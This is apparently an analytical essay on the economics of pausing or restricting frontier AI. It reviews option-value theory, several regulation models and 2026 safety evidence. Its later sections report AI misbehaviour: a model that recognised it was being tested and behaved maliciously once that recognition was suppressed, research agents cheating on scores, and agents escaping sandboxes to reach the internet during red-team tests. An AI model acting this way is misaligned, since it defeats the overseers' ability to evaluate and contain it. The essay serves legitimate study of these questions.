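Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that people can get without developing anything from information that only development provides. Finding out whether there is oil off the California coast requires drilling, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of plants without clearing the forest they grow in. They thought most environmental questions were more like the plants. They agree that the case for some development is stronger when only development provides the information. How much development is justified then depends on how quickly further development stops providing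 new information. If people can learn nearly everything from a small trial, there is no need to develop the rest.

All of this depends on the size of the loss. In the table, p stays at 10 per cent, and the assumptions are that waiting reveals the truth and that people recover the full benefit after a repeal.

| Loss from a catastrophe (L) | Value of going ahead now | How likely can a permanent restriction be before waiting loses? |
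|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | Waiting loses even if repeal is certain |
| 90 | 9 | 0 per cent |
| 100 | 8 | 11 per cent |
| 135 | 4.5 | 50 per cent |
| 180 | 0 | 100 per cent |
| 1,000 | −82 | Waiting wins even if repeal never comes |

At a loss of 1,000, going ahead is worth 18 − 100 = −82, while a restriction is worth between 0 and 9, so restricting AI is better whatever the chance of repeal, r. That chance still affects which restriction to choose, since one that governments will lift is worth up to 9 more than one they won't. Over a longer horizon, a permanent ban would deprive people of the benefit in more periods, so the loss would have to be larger before r stopped affecting whether to restrict AI.

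This formally supports Katja Grace's view that the stakes of underregulation outweigh everything else, but the result depends on p as well as L. With a loss of 1,000, r matters again once p falls below about 2 per cent, and below about 1 per cent going ahead is better whatever the value of r. Critics who think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely can therefore accept the calculation and still oppose a pause.

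Critics can also deny that a permanent restriction is worth 0. Matthew Barnett and wolajacy take seriously the idea that permanent stagnation would be a catastrophe of its own. Suppose L is 1,000, p is 10 per cent, and a government that learns AI is safe has a 10 per cent chance of keeping its ban forever. Going ahead would be the better choice only if the permanent ban were about as bad as the AI catastrophe, with a loss of roughly 1,000. If that chance were 50 per cent, a loss of about 190 would be enough. So a critic who argues from stagnation needs to estimate both how likely it is and how bad it would be.

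### Sunk policy costs against lasting damage

A restriction can also use up resources that can't be recovered, a problem environmental economists have also met in climate policy. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) explains that while people are still learning, they may want to emit less in case the damage turns out to be permanent, but they may also want to spend less on pollution controls in case the equipment turns out to be useless.

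Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls these sunk benefits and sunk costs. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both. Ignoring a policy's sunk costs makes early action look too attractive, and ignoring its sunk benefits, the lasting damage that early action prevents, makes early action look less attractive than it is. Pindyck summarises earlier work by Kolstad, which found that if a policy has no sunk costs, the faster people expect to learn, the less they should pollute now. If at least part of the cost is sunk, the effect of uncertainty could go either way.

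In Pindyck's model, a pollutant builds up and slowly fades, and the harm each ton does drifts unpredictably over time. In his main numerical example, the pollutant fades at 2 per cent a year and the harm is currently $20 a ton. A government can permanently end emissions of 300,000 tons a year by spending $2 billion that it can never recover. If the harm were certain to stay the same, the government should act at once, because the threshold for acting would be $16 a ton. If the harm varies by about 20 per cent a year, the government should wait until it reaches $32. If it varies by 40 per cent, the threshold rises to almost $60.

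The threshold is lower if the pollutant fades more slowly, because more of the damage done while waiting will last. But uncertainty is still a reason to delay in every version Pindyck tries. He explains that adopting the policy commits society to all its future costs, while waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution.

Both halves of that explanation can fail for AI. Some harms build up gradually, such as the loss of jobs to automation, and waiting another month to regulate them adds about a month's worth of harm. But if a single training run could produce a system nobody can control, all the damage might come at once during one more month of inaction. A ban the legislature can repeal next year commits people to one year of its costs, plus whatever they fail to recover afterwards. The less likely repeal is, the closer the ban comes to the sunk policy in Pindyck's model. He concedes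 that assuming all policy costs are sunk may be extreme.

Pindyck also mentions a climate model by Urvashi Narain and Anthony Fisher in which a catastrophe may strike at any time and permanently reduce everyone's welfare to zero. He says this kind of uncertainty has very little effect beyond making people discount the future more heavily, since the future may never come. The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks because people in that model know how the danger depends on pollution, even though they don't know when the catastrophe will strike. In the AI debate, the size of the danger is the main thing people hope to learn.

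Other models lead to different conclusions. Saphores and Carr found no simple rule when uncertainty about the environment is small, because lasting damage is a reason to act early and sunk investment is a reason to wait. When that uncertainty is large enough, they found that people should curb emissions immediately. Uncertainty alone therefore cannot settle whether to regulate early. The answer also depends on how much of the policy's cost is sunk, how long the damage lasts, how much of it could happen during the wait, and what people are uncertain about.

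### Expecting to learn can favour less caution

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result holds for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a road. But many AI rules set amounts, such as how much computing power to allow or how much testing to require. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) noted that some conclusions about option value need changing when people choose how much to develop.

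Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a condition for whether expecting better information should lead people to develop less or more at first. Let x be the amount they develop in the first period, and let π be their beliefs about the danger when they choose again. J(x, π) is the best result they can then expect, and its slope in x is how much a little more early development would add to that result. If the slope is a concave function of π, people who expect better information should develop no more in the first period than those who expect worse. If it is convex, they should develop no less.

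Good information spreads out the beliefs a person might end up with. Someone who now puts the danger at 10 per cent will put it at either 0 or 100 per cent after a decisive test. Spreading a function's inputs around the same average lowers the average output if the function is concave and raises it if the function is convex. So the prospect of learning can raise or lower the value of early development, depending on the shape of the function.

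A small example shows how the prospect of learning can reduce early precaution. Suppose people need ten units of protection by the end of the second period if AI is dangerous and none if it is safe, and that falling short would be intolerable. Providing s units in one period costs s², so it costs more to provide them all at once than to spread them out. If people will learn nothing before the end, they must provide all ten units, and the cheapest plan is five in each period. If they will learn the truth after the first period, and the chance of danger is 10 per cent, they should begin with only about 0.9 units and add the other 9.1 if AI proves dangerous. This cuts early precaution by more than four fifths, but only because the example assumes that late protection is as good as early protection. Starting with so little would be reckless if the catastrophe could strike in the first period.

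Climate economists have found the same effect in more realistic models. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails Epstein's conditions, so his theorem does not settle whether the prospect of learning favours early cuts. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) found that whether expected scientific progress should lead people to take precautions sooner depends on their attitude to risk. One measure of that attitude is the percentage by which an extra dollar loses value to people when they become 1 per cent richer. In one standard class of models, expected progress favours earlier precaution if this figure is below one and later precaution if it is above one.

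Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that economists have overemphasized the exceptions. They show that several published conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the original result can hold even when one of them fails. They regard the true exceptions as special cases that probably matter little in practice. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) again defends the result but finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

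For AI, the case for waiting is therefore strongest when the choice is closest to all-or-nothing, such as whether to build a system that nobody could switch off. The prospect of learning more is much less useful for deciding how strict a testing rule should be this year.

### Rinehart's case for delaying AI bills

Rinehart uses the theory of real options to argue that government shouldn't rush to keep up with AI. In a new market, legislators who wait can see where the problems are. He quotes the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan, who describe some investments as a choice between adopting now and deferring the decision. He thinks regulators have the same choice.

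He treats passing the bill as the irreversible decision and the spread of AI as something governments can respond to later. But Hall and Khan's description applies just as well to a dangerous training run, which a company can start now or put off until more is known. Someone who counted only starting the training run as irreversible could use the same theory to argue for a ban.

Rinehart's argument for waiting is strong when people can correct the harm. If an employer's software discriminates against some applicants, courts can order compensation and the employer can replace the software. Existing laws also stay in force while legislators wait to pass new ones. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, and he also points to powers to protect consumers and recall products. Many of the bills he has in mind are state bills, and he thinks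 the federal government should handle speculative risks.

On existential risk he says only that "detection is more important than prevention". The two-period example can show how good detection would have to be. Let d be the chance that authorities spot a dangerous system and stop it before it causes a catastrophe. Leaving AI unrestricted is then worth 18 − 0.1(1 − d)L. A restriction that the government lifts on time is worth 9. For leaving AI unrestricted to be worth as much, d has to be 10 per cent if the loss L is 100, and 91 per cent if it is 1,000. Even if every restriction were permanent, and so worth nothing, d would have to exceed 82 per cent at the larger loss for leaving AI unrestricted to be better.

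When both decisions are irreversible, Rinehart's argument still holds for moderate losses. For extinction, it holds only if detection is very reliable, and he doesn't estimate how reliable it is. His emphasis on detection also supports some early laws, since inspectors may need legal powers to see what developers are training. And if Peter Barnett is right that governments may lose the ability to halt AI, waiting may not preserve legislators' option to act later.

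In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) divides the expected loss from wrongly blocking a technology by the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. Regulators should block the technology if this ratio is low enough and allow it if the ratio is high enough. In between, they should wait and monitor, for instance through a regulatory sandbox, which is a trial limited in length and scale. For powerful AI, this assumes that a failure during the trial would also be limited.

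The width of the middle range depends on how well scientists can tell safe systems from dangerous ones. If they can't tell them apart at all, the range disappears, and regulators should block whenever the ratio is below one. With the original figures, including a loss of 100, the ratio is 9 to 10 for a one-period halt, which regulators would impose, and 18 to 10 for a permanent halt, which they would refuse. But regulators who judged each period separately would halt AI in the first period, learn nothing, and face a ratio of 9 to 10 again in the second. They would halt again, ending up with the permanent halt they would have refused at the start, which is worth 0, compared with 8 for going ahead.

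## Models of learning by waiting and learning by doing

The regulators in the last example keep renewing their halt because they learn nothing while it lasts. Whether real regulators would do the same depends on where knowledge about AI comes from. Economists speak of learning by waiting when knowledge grows as time passes, and learning by doing when it comes only from building, scaling up or deploying the technology. Since 2023 several economists have built models of AI regulation, and much of their disagreement about how fast to go comes from their assumptions about learning.

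### Learning as time passes

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy of many sectors, such as schools and banks, that all use an old technology. Each sector can switch to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. But the new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster strikes, every sector that has switched suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even once it was clear that pupils were learning less.

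Nobody knows at the outset whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes people a little more confident that it isn't. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. People learn at this pace whether every sector has switched or none has. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this mostly for simplicity, though they argue that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is in full use.

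Let µ be the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η the chance that a sector could not switch back. A sector should switch once

extra output now > µ × λ × η × (lasting loss if the sector is stuck).

As µ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, more sectors pass this test, starting with those where the harm would be smallest. The best path is therefore to adopt the technology gradually and speed up only when people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

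Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that faster growth in a technology can justify slower adoption. They assume that damage is proportional to what the technology can do, so a sector that cannot abandon a fast-improving technology suffers fast-growing harm. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a yearly harm that starts at 1 has a present value of about 71 if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and 500 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Faster growth also raises the present value of the benefits, but a sector that switches a few years late still gets nearly all of them.

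In the example, the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. All sectors have switched to the new technology after about 40 years if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and after almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent. The paper's formula also implies that the first sectors should switch sooner in the fast case, around year 9 instead of year 18, because the new technology gets ahead sooner. After that, it should spread much more slowly than in the slow case.

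These dates depend heavily on the chosen numbers. The growth rate of 3.8 per cent is just below the discount rate, and the recommended adoption falls to zero as the two converge. The 20 per cent starting figure is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, but the damage in the example is only one to five times a sector's output, and society continues afterwards.

Acemoglu and Lensman name several changes that could alter the result. Early adoption might help people learn, which would be a reason to experiment in a few sectors, or it might add to the risk. If regulation or anything else could prevent misuse, faster adoption could be best. They also say the values of the main quantities are hugely uncertain.

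Private firms in the model switch to AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to close the most dangerous sectors to AI until a set date and leave the others open. Under the paper's assumptions, this restriction does not slow learning.

### Learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this assumption "lab learning" and instead assumes that learning comes from use. A planner chooses how widely people use AI in each of two periods, from not at all to fully. Full use brings a benefit b per period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The chance that the planner discovers the harm in time for the second period equals the share of adoption in the first, so half adoption gives a 50 per cent chance and no adoption gives no chance.

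Suppose first that people can stop using AI once they know it is harmful. If µ is the chance that AI is harmful and δ is the weight the planner gives to the second period, full adoption is worth

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b.

The last term is the second period's benefit, which people collect only if AI proves safe. The total is positive whenever

µ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

(The manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs give a plus.) Without learning, the planner would adopt AI only if µ were below b/d. With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, learning raises this limit from 25 to 39 per cent. A planner who expects AI to do more harm than good may therefore still adopt it to learn whether that is true.

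If people cannot reduce their use afterwards, the planner has to weigh the benefit of learning against the risk of being stuck with too much adoption. The table gives the best level of first-period adoption for the same numbers, calculated from Gans's payoffs.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No way to learn | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
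| 20 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 69 per cent |
| 28 per cent | None | 100 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 35 per cent | None | 100 per cent | None |
| 45 per cent | None | None | None |

Acemoglu and Lensman found that irreversibility makes an optimistic planner more careful. But a mildly pessimistic planner, at 28 per cent, should still allow AI in part of the economy, even though the same planner should ban it if learning were impossible.

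In Gans's model, a complete ban reduces the chance of learning the truth while waiting (q in the earlier two-period example) to zero. This is the most extreme form of the critics' point about learning, and it assumes that laboratory tests reveal nothing. Gans accepts that testing before release works well for drugs, buildings and many physical products, which behave much the same in tests as in ordinary use. He expects it to work badly where the harm depends on how people respond. For instance, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change people's behaviour after a wide release.

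He considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, but not the possibility that AI might concentrate power among a few people. His planner always survives to make the second decision, so the argument for early adoption does not apply to a catastrophe that kills everyone. He also notes that one country can learn from AI use in another. A national ban therefore prevents less learning than a worldwide one, although every country may want to leave the experiment to others.

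Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put the case for learning by doing more strongly when he told an interviewer that the only way to deal with AI's risks properly "is to ship product and learn". Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) quote him in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, but they recommend a limited trial before a full release. They call this beta testing, which in their usage includes both trials with a small group of users and red-teaming, in which experts look for weaknesses.

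In their model, the chance that a trial with n users produces useful information is

(n/κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users needed to be certain of it and α is a number between 0 and 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is one half, 100 users give a 10 per cent chance and 2,500 give a 50 per cent chance. The first few users add most to that chance, so even when a full release would be too risky, some trial is always worthwhile. The best size grows with the expected value of a safe product and shrinks with the expected harm from each extra user.

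Guerreiro and colleagues also explain why a tax on harm would not be enough. Developers in the model are more optimistic than society, so they expect to pay little tax for damage and release too much. A regulator could correct for this by taxing optimists more, but it cannot observe developers' beliefs, and optimists would pretend to be pessimists to pay less. The regulator does better by setting the size of the trial and then using the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw the product. Financial regulators already do something similar. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test new products on limited groups of customers in 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have followed.

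This result assumes that the regulator can reverse the first release with no effects remaining in the second period, and that the harm during the trial grows with the number of users. Both assumptions are reasonable for a loan product or a chatbot that gives bad advice, but neither would hold for a model that could copy itself out of the trial.

### A speed limit on a path that can only rise

People probably learn about most technologies both by waiting and by doing. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two in one model. A company chooses the scale of a technology over time. It can keep the scale constant, which means waiting, or increase it by building or deploying more. It can never reduce the scale, because nobody can undo what the company has already built or released. That makes learning by doing risky, while learning by waiting postpones the benefits.

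People can learn by waiting or by doing, and some facts emerge only after both. For example, a side effect might appear only after millions of people have used a product for several years. New evidence may also change how people interpret old evidence. After a large model fails, researchers may realize that an oddity in a smaller one was a warning.

The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is more willing to take risks than society is, either because it does not bear all the harm or because it gains more than others if things go well. The regulator does not know exactly what the company knows or how far its interests differ from society's.

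Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date the regulator sets a maximum scale, and the company may do whatever it likes within that limit without paying anything. The regulator chooses the limit by working out how it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It raises the limit after good news. After bad news it may leave the limit unchanged, and a company already at the limit must then pause. It never lowers the limit, because the company could not comply.

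The paper's first theorem guarantees that society does at least as well under the speed limit as if the regulator ran the technology itself, whatever the company knows and however much more it likes risk. No other scheme of caps, taxes or fees can do better in the worst case, because the company might have no private knowledge to contribute. A company at the limit is following the path the regulator would have chosen. A company that stays below it must see some advantage in waiting, such as a chance that bad news will arrive. Because the company likes risk more than society does, a danger large enough to slow it down is also large enough for society to want it to slow down.

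The second theorem concerns a regulator that cannot commit to a scheme in advance. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, then of the schemes with the guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace halfway through. For instance, a regulator that had promised to reward companies for scaling all the way up to the limit could later do better by dropping the reward, so that a company with private doubts would stop early.

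This bears on r, the chance that a government fails to lift a restriction when it should. A regulator that wants the best for society would raise the speed limit as the evidence improved, even if no law forced it to. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator has that aim, so the theorem doesn't cover the regulators the critics worry about, who fear blame or answer to voters and companies with other interests.

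The guarantee would also fail for a company more cautious than society, since an upper limit cannot make anyone go faster. The theorems do not determine how high the limit should be for any real technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that to democratic debate, along with who should decide and how to enforce the limit. They add that their result still holds if people use the extra time to make the technology safer as well as to study it.

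Koh and Sanguanmoo also think that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal. That is some evidence for learning by doing. But even if the models of those years had had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, nine times out of ten people would still be here to say that the pause had been unnecessary. The lack of significant harm is also better evidence about the scales that companies have reached than about larger ones. And they were writing in early June 2026, before OpenAI paused its biggest training run over Astra's hacking abilities.

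### Learning how to make AI safe

In these four models, people mostly want to find out whether the technology is harmful. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, instead starts from a known danger and asks whether safety research can reduce it fast enough. (This is Li Gan of Texas A&M University, not Joshua Gans.) In his model, nobody knows how much protection a month of safety research provides.

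A regulator in the model promises to keep within two limits, a risk ceiling and a deadline. The risk ceiling limits the chance, in any month, that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The deadline limits how many months any milestone in AI's abilities may be delayed compared with unregulated development. This deadline represents the lead over a rival country, which could overtake a developer that fell too far behind.

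Gan takes his main inputs from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group estimates that, at full speed, AI would go from automating all software engineering to outdoing top experts at almost every mental task in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. It also estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up, and that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to about 40 per cent. From this last figure Gan derives a "fitted" productivity, at which a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. All of these numbers are judgments or derived from judgments. For comparison, he cites surveys in which AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent.

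The arithmetic shows when the two promises conflict.

1. Without any safety research, the strongest model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times.
2. If every chip worked on safety at the fitted productivity, one halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them about 17.2 months.
3. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so researchers have 30 months.
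4. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, no rule can keep both promises.

This is only a minimum, because it leaves no chips for building the stronger models. Gan's policy for building them is to learn first and then replay. For a year, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research and doesn't improve its models. Its computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year it has four times as much. It can then do the research on stronger models that it would have done without the pause, using 12.5 per cent of its computing power instead of 50 per cent. It reaches every milestone exactly a year late and can keep using all its remaining chips for safety research.

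Both promises hold in the replay if the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, against 75 per cent at full speed in the fitted scenario, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. If regulators could rule out productivity below the fitted value, a version with 7.5 months of learning would also leave a risk of 8 per cent, and customers would lose only 4.1 per cent. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value, Gan neither finds a policy that works nor proves that none exists.

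The loss looks small partly because most of the five years' value comes late, when AI is better and chips are plentiful. Under the 13 per cent version, customers get nothing for the first 30 months. Yet Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing at the usual rate, 32-fold over those months. Somebody would have to pay for the added chips while the developer had no sales. If growth slowed, the replay would need a larger share of the chips and leave fewer for safety.

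The ceiling also gives less protection than it seems to. A developer that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would run a 77 per cent risk of catastrophe. The replay is much safer because its danger stays well below the ceiling until near the end.

In Gan's main scenario, learning early is better because everything researchers discover on weak models also protects against strong ones. He also tests a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, and half of what researchers knew at the start loses its value by the end. A year-long pause then works best if it begins in the tenth month, but this is only modestly better than pausing at once, leaving a risk of 27 per cent instead of 30. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can do harm. One rule that limits capability research then raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points,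 because people live with dangerous models for longer. The best policy in the model therefore depends on how safety research actually proceeds, which is an empirical question.

### Which error forecloses more learning

The table also counts knowledge that arrives too late to act on as lost learning, because it is of little use. Only Gan models an irreversible catastrophe. In the other four models people survive the harm, so their rows do not cover extinction.

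| Model | How people learn | Effect of overregulation | Effect of underregulation | Which error forecloses more learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time passes | None, as knowledge arrives anyway | Knowledge comes too late for sectors that cannot switch back | Underregulation |
| Gans, reversible use | People use AI widely | Less use means less evidence, and a full ban means none | People learn quickly and can stop | Overregulation |
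| Gans, irreversible use | People use AI widely | Less use means less evidence, and a full ban means none | People learn quickly but cannot stop | Depends on how likely harm is |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | A limited group tries AI first | A ban on trials stops learning, but a ban on full release alone does not | People learn, but everyone is exposed to the harm meanwhile | Overregulation, if it bans even trials |
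| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both time and scale | People miss what only a larger scale would reveal | Companies scale up before slower evidence arrives | Depends on which evidence matters more |
| Gan | Researchers work on safety | More time to learn, if the freed chips go to safety research | Strong models arrive before the research is ready | Underregulation, unless safety research achieves little |

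## Whether slowing frontier AI slows the research that would make it safe

In Gan's model, safety researchers learn a great deal during a year-long pause, but many critics of a pause expect that real researchers would learn very little. The disagreement is about q, the chance that holding back yields decisive knowledge. By late 2026, safety research and pauses that AI companies had carried out provided some evidence about q.

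### Belrose's argument and the replies

Nora Belrose, a critic of pausing AI development, argued in 2023 that a pause would hold back alignment research. Nobody gets a complex system right the first time, she argued, so researchers need to watch a system misbehave, choose a correction and try again. She expected a pause to leave them testing ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, the most capable model at the time, and she thought developers could already align those models pretty well.

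Belrose based her argument on the history of the field. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally experimented on toy systems. MIRI, which led much of the theoretical work, has since said that its efforts failed. Once capable models existed, developers found ways to turn them into helpful assistants, for example by training them on people's ratings of their answers. Some of these methods arguably also made the models more capable. Belrose took this as a sign that alignment and capability research are almost inseparable, and that one may not progress well while the other is paused.

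The history supports a weaker conclusion, because researchers before 2020 had no capable models, whereas researchers in a pause would keep the ones that exist. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, thought that year's models could already teach people a huge amount about alignment. He would have wanted an immediate worldwide pause if everyone had shared his views. (He discloses a financial interest in OpenAI and Anthropic through his marriage to Anthropic's president.) Belrose herself pointed out that researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. That is a reason to expect that researchers could run useful experiments on an unchanged model for many years.

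Other people who replied to Belrose doubted that anyone could check how well aligned GPT-4 was. Researchers had no reliable way to tell a model that would behave well everywhere from one that had only learned to behave well in training. One critic objected to Belrose's optimism on the grounds that GPT-4 was too simple to have the hidden goals people worry about. This objection also supports her case against a pause, because if GPT-4 had no hidden goals, studying it for longer would not have taught anyone how to find them.

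### What a restriction would leave running

People can learn about AI safety by training stronger models, by releasing them, by studying existing models, or by using existing models as researchers. Few proposed restrictions would stop all of these. The table gives rough judgements for three kinds of restriction.

| Restriction | Training stronger models | Releasing them | Studying existing models | Using existing models as researchers |
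|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on frontier training | Stops | Stops once finished models are out | Continues | Continues |
| Ban on releasing new models | Continues | Stops | Continues, but outsiders can't study the new ones | Continues, with the best models only inside companies |
| Limit on all large-scale computing | Stops | Mostly stops | Slows | Slows sharply |

The wording of a halt on training matters, because much alignment research consists of training an existing model further to see whether it behaves better. A ban on all training would stop this research, but a limit based on computing power would not, since these experiments can need very little of it.

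Some faults appear only when people use a new model. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and restored access. A ban on public release would not have prevented this discovery. A halt on training might have prevented it, but would also have prevented the fault itself, and knowing about the fault is useful mainly to people who intend to build such models.

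### Two safety studies from 2026

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a way to read some of what a model represents internally but doesn't write. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and processes them in layers. For each layer, the researchers calculated how small changes in these numbers would affect the words the model produces, then or later, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. With these averages, they can list the words a model is inclined to produce at any moment, including words it never writes. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared on the list just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

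The method is useful in safety testing. During some tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared on the list, which suggests the model had recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies it had not shown before. Critics in 2023 had complained that researchers lacked this kind of tool. It is still incomplete because its basic form only finds concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so an empty list does not prove that a model has no hidden goal.

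This work did not need the newest model. The researchers mainly used Sonnet 4.5, checked the key results on two other models of the same generation, and did some analyses on Opus 4.6. Other Anthropic researchers were using Opus 4.8 by August. A halt on training that began early in 2026 would still have allowed nearly all of this work, but one that began in 2023 would have prevented at least this version of it, because none of these models existed then.

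In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents do the research. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct one fault at a time in small open models. The ten faults included deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score based on public tests. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours. The researchers hid one test for each fault from the agents and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

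The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, and also worked on the hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours devising methods and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for the human researchers.

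The comparison favors the agents because their result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, whereas the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. The check for side effects was also loose. For five of the ten faults, the winning method passed even though it lowered the model's instruction-following score by 9.5 to 12 points.

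The study needed a capable AI researcher, but perhaps not the most capable one. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) had already described an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with very little human help. Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the corrected version scored 65 per cent on a simulated audit, close to the 72 per cent scored by the version Anthropic released. A pause that began in August 2026 would therefore have left researchers with models good enough for this work. Belrose was right, though, that models better than GPT-4 would make new kinds of alignment research possible.

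Agents like these need a test that scores their work. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults have no test yet because they are new or rare, and that others may appear only over days of work, which makes experiments on them slow. The researchers also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by re-running the same method in the hope of a lucky score. During a pause, automated researchers might correct many known faults without finding out whether a much stronger model would be safe.

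### What companies learned from their own pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Staff used the time to attack their own research environments to find weaknesses and to monitor more of what the models did. The new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern and adds an estimated 20 per cent to the cost of running the models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

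A second pause began in September, after a research model got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. To test its defences, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI fixed these and informed the software's maintainers. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. Brotli's maintainers have since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the work also benefited people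 outside OpenAI.

OpenAI mainly wanted to know whether its models could escape, and in 11 days it got a useful but provisional answer. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that an earlier review had found several more weaknesses. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. OpenAI had a more ambitious aim for its largest run. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* quotes the company as wanting to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Evidence of alignment is closer to what supporters of a long pause hope to gain, and it is much harder to establish than whether a model can reach the internet.

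Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer. In September it published an assessment of how its models had behaved in its own security incidents. Anthropic found no single cause, but what it calls biased reasoning had become less common from one production model to the next, and it tentatively credits changes in training. Its pre-release tests had not detected the problem. It has since added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see what a model does when it can't succeed within the rules. Staff at both companies discovered the faults by running models, and the pauses gave OpenAI's staff time to correct them.

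### How much a year of delay has to achieve

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for what he calls capability restraint, because safety research takes time and developers who build the next generation of AI before they know how to make it safe may destroy humanity. He accepts that delay also leads to deaths, and asks how much a year of delay would have to achieve to justify them.

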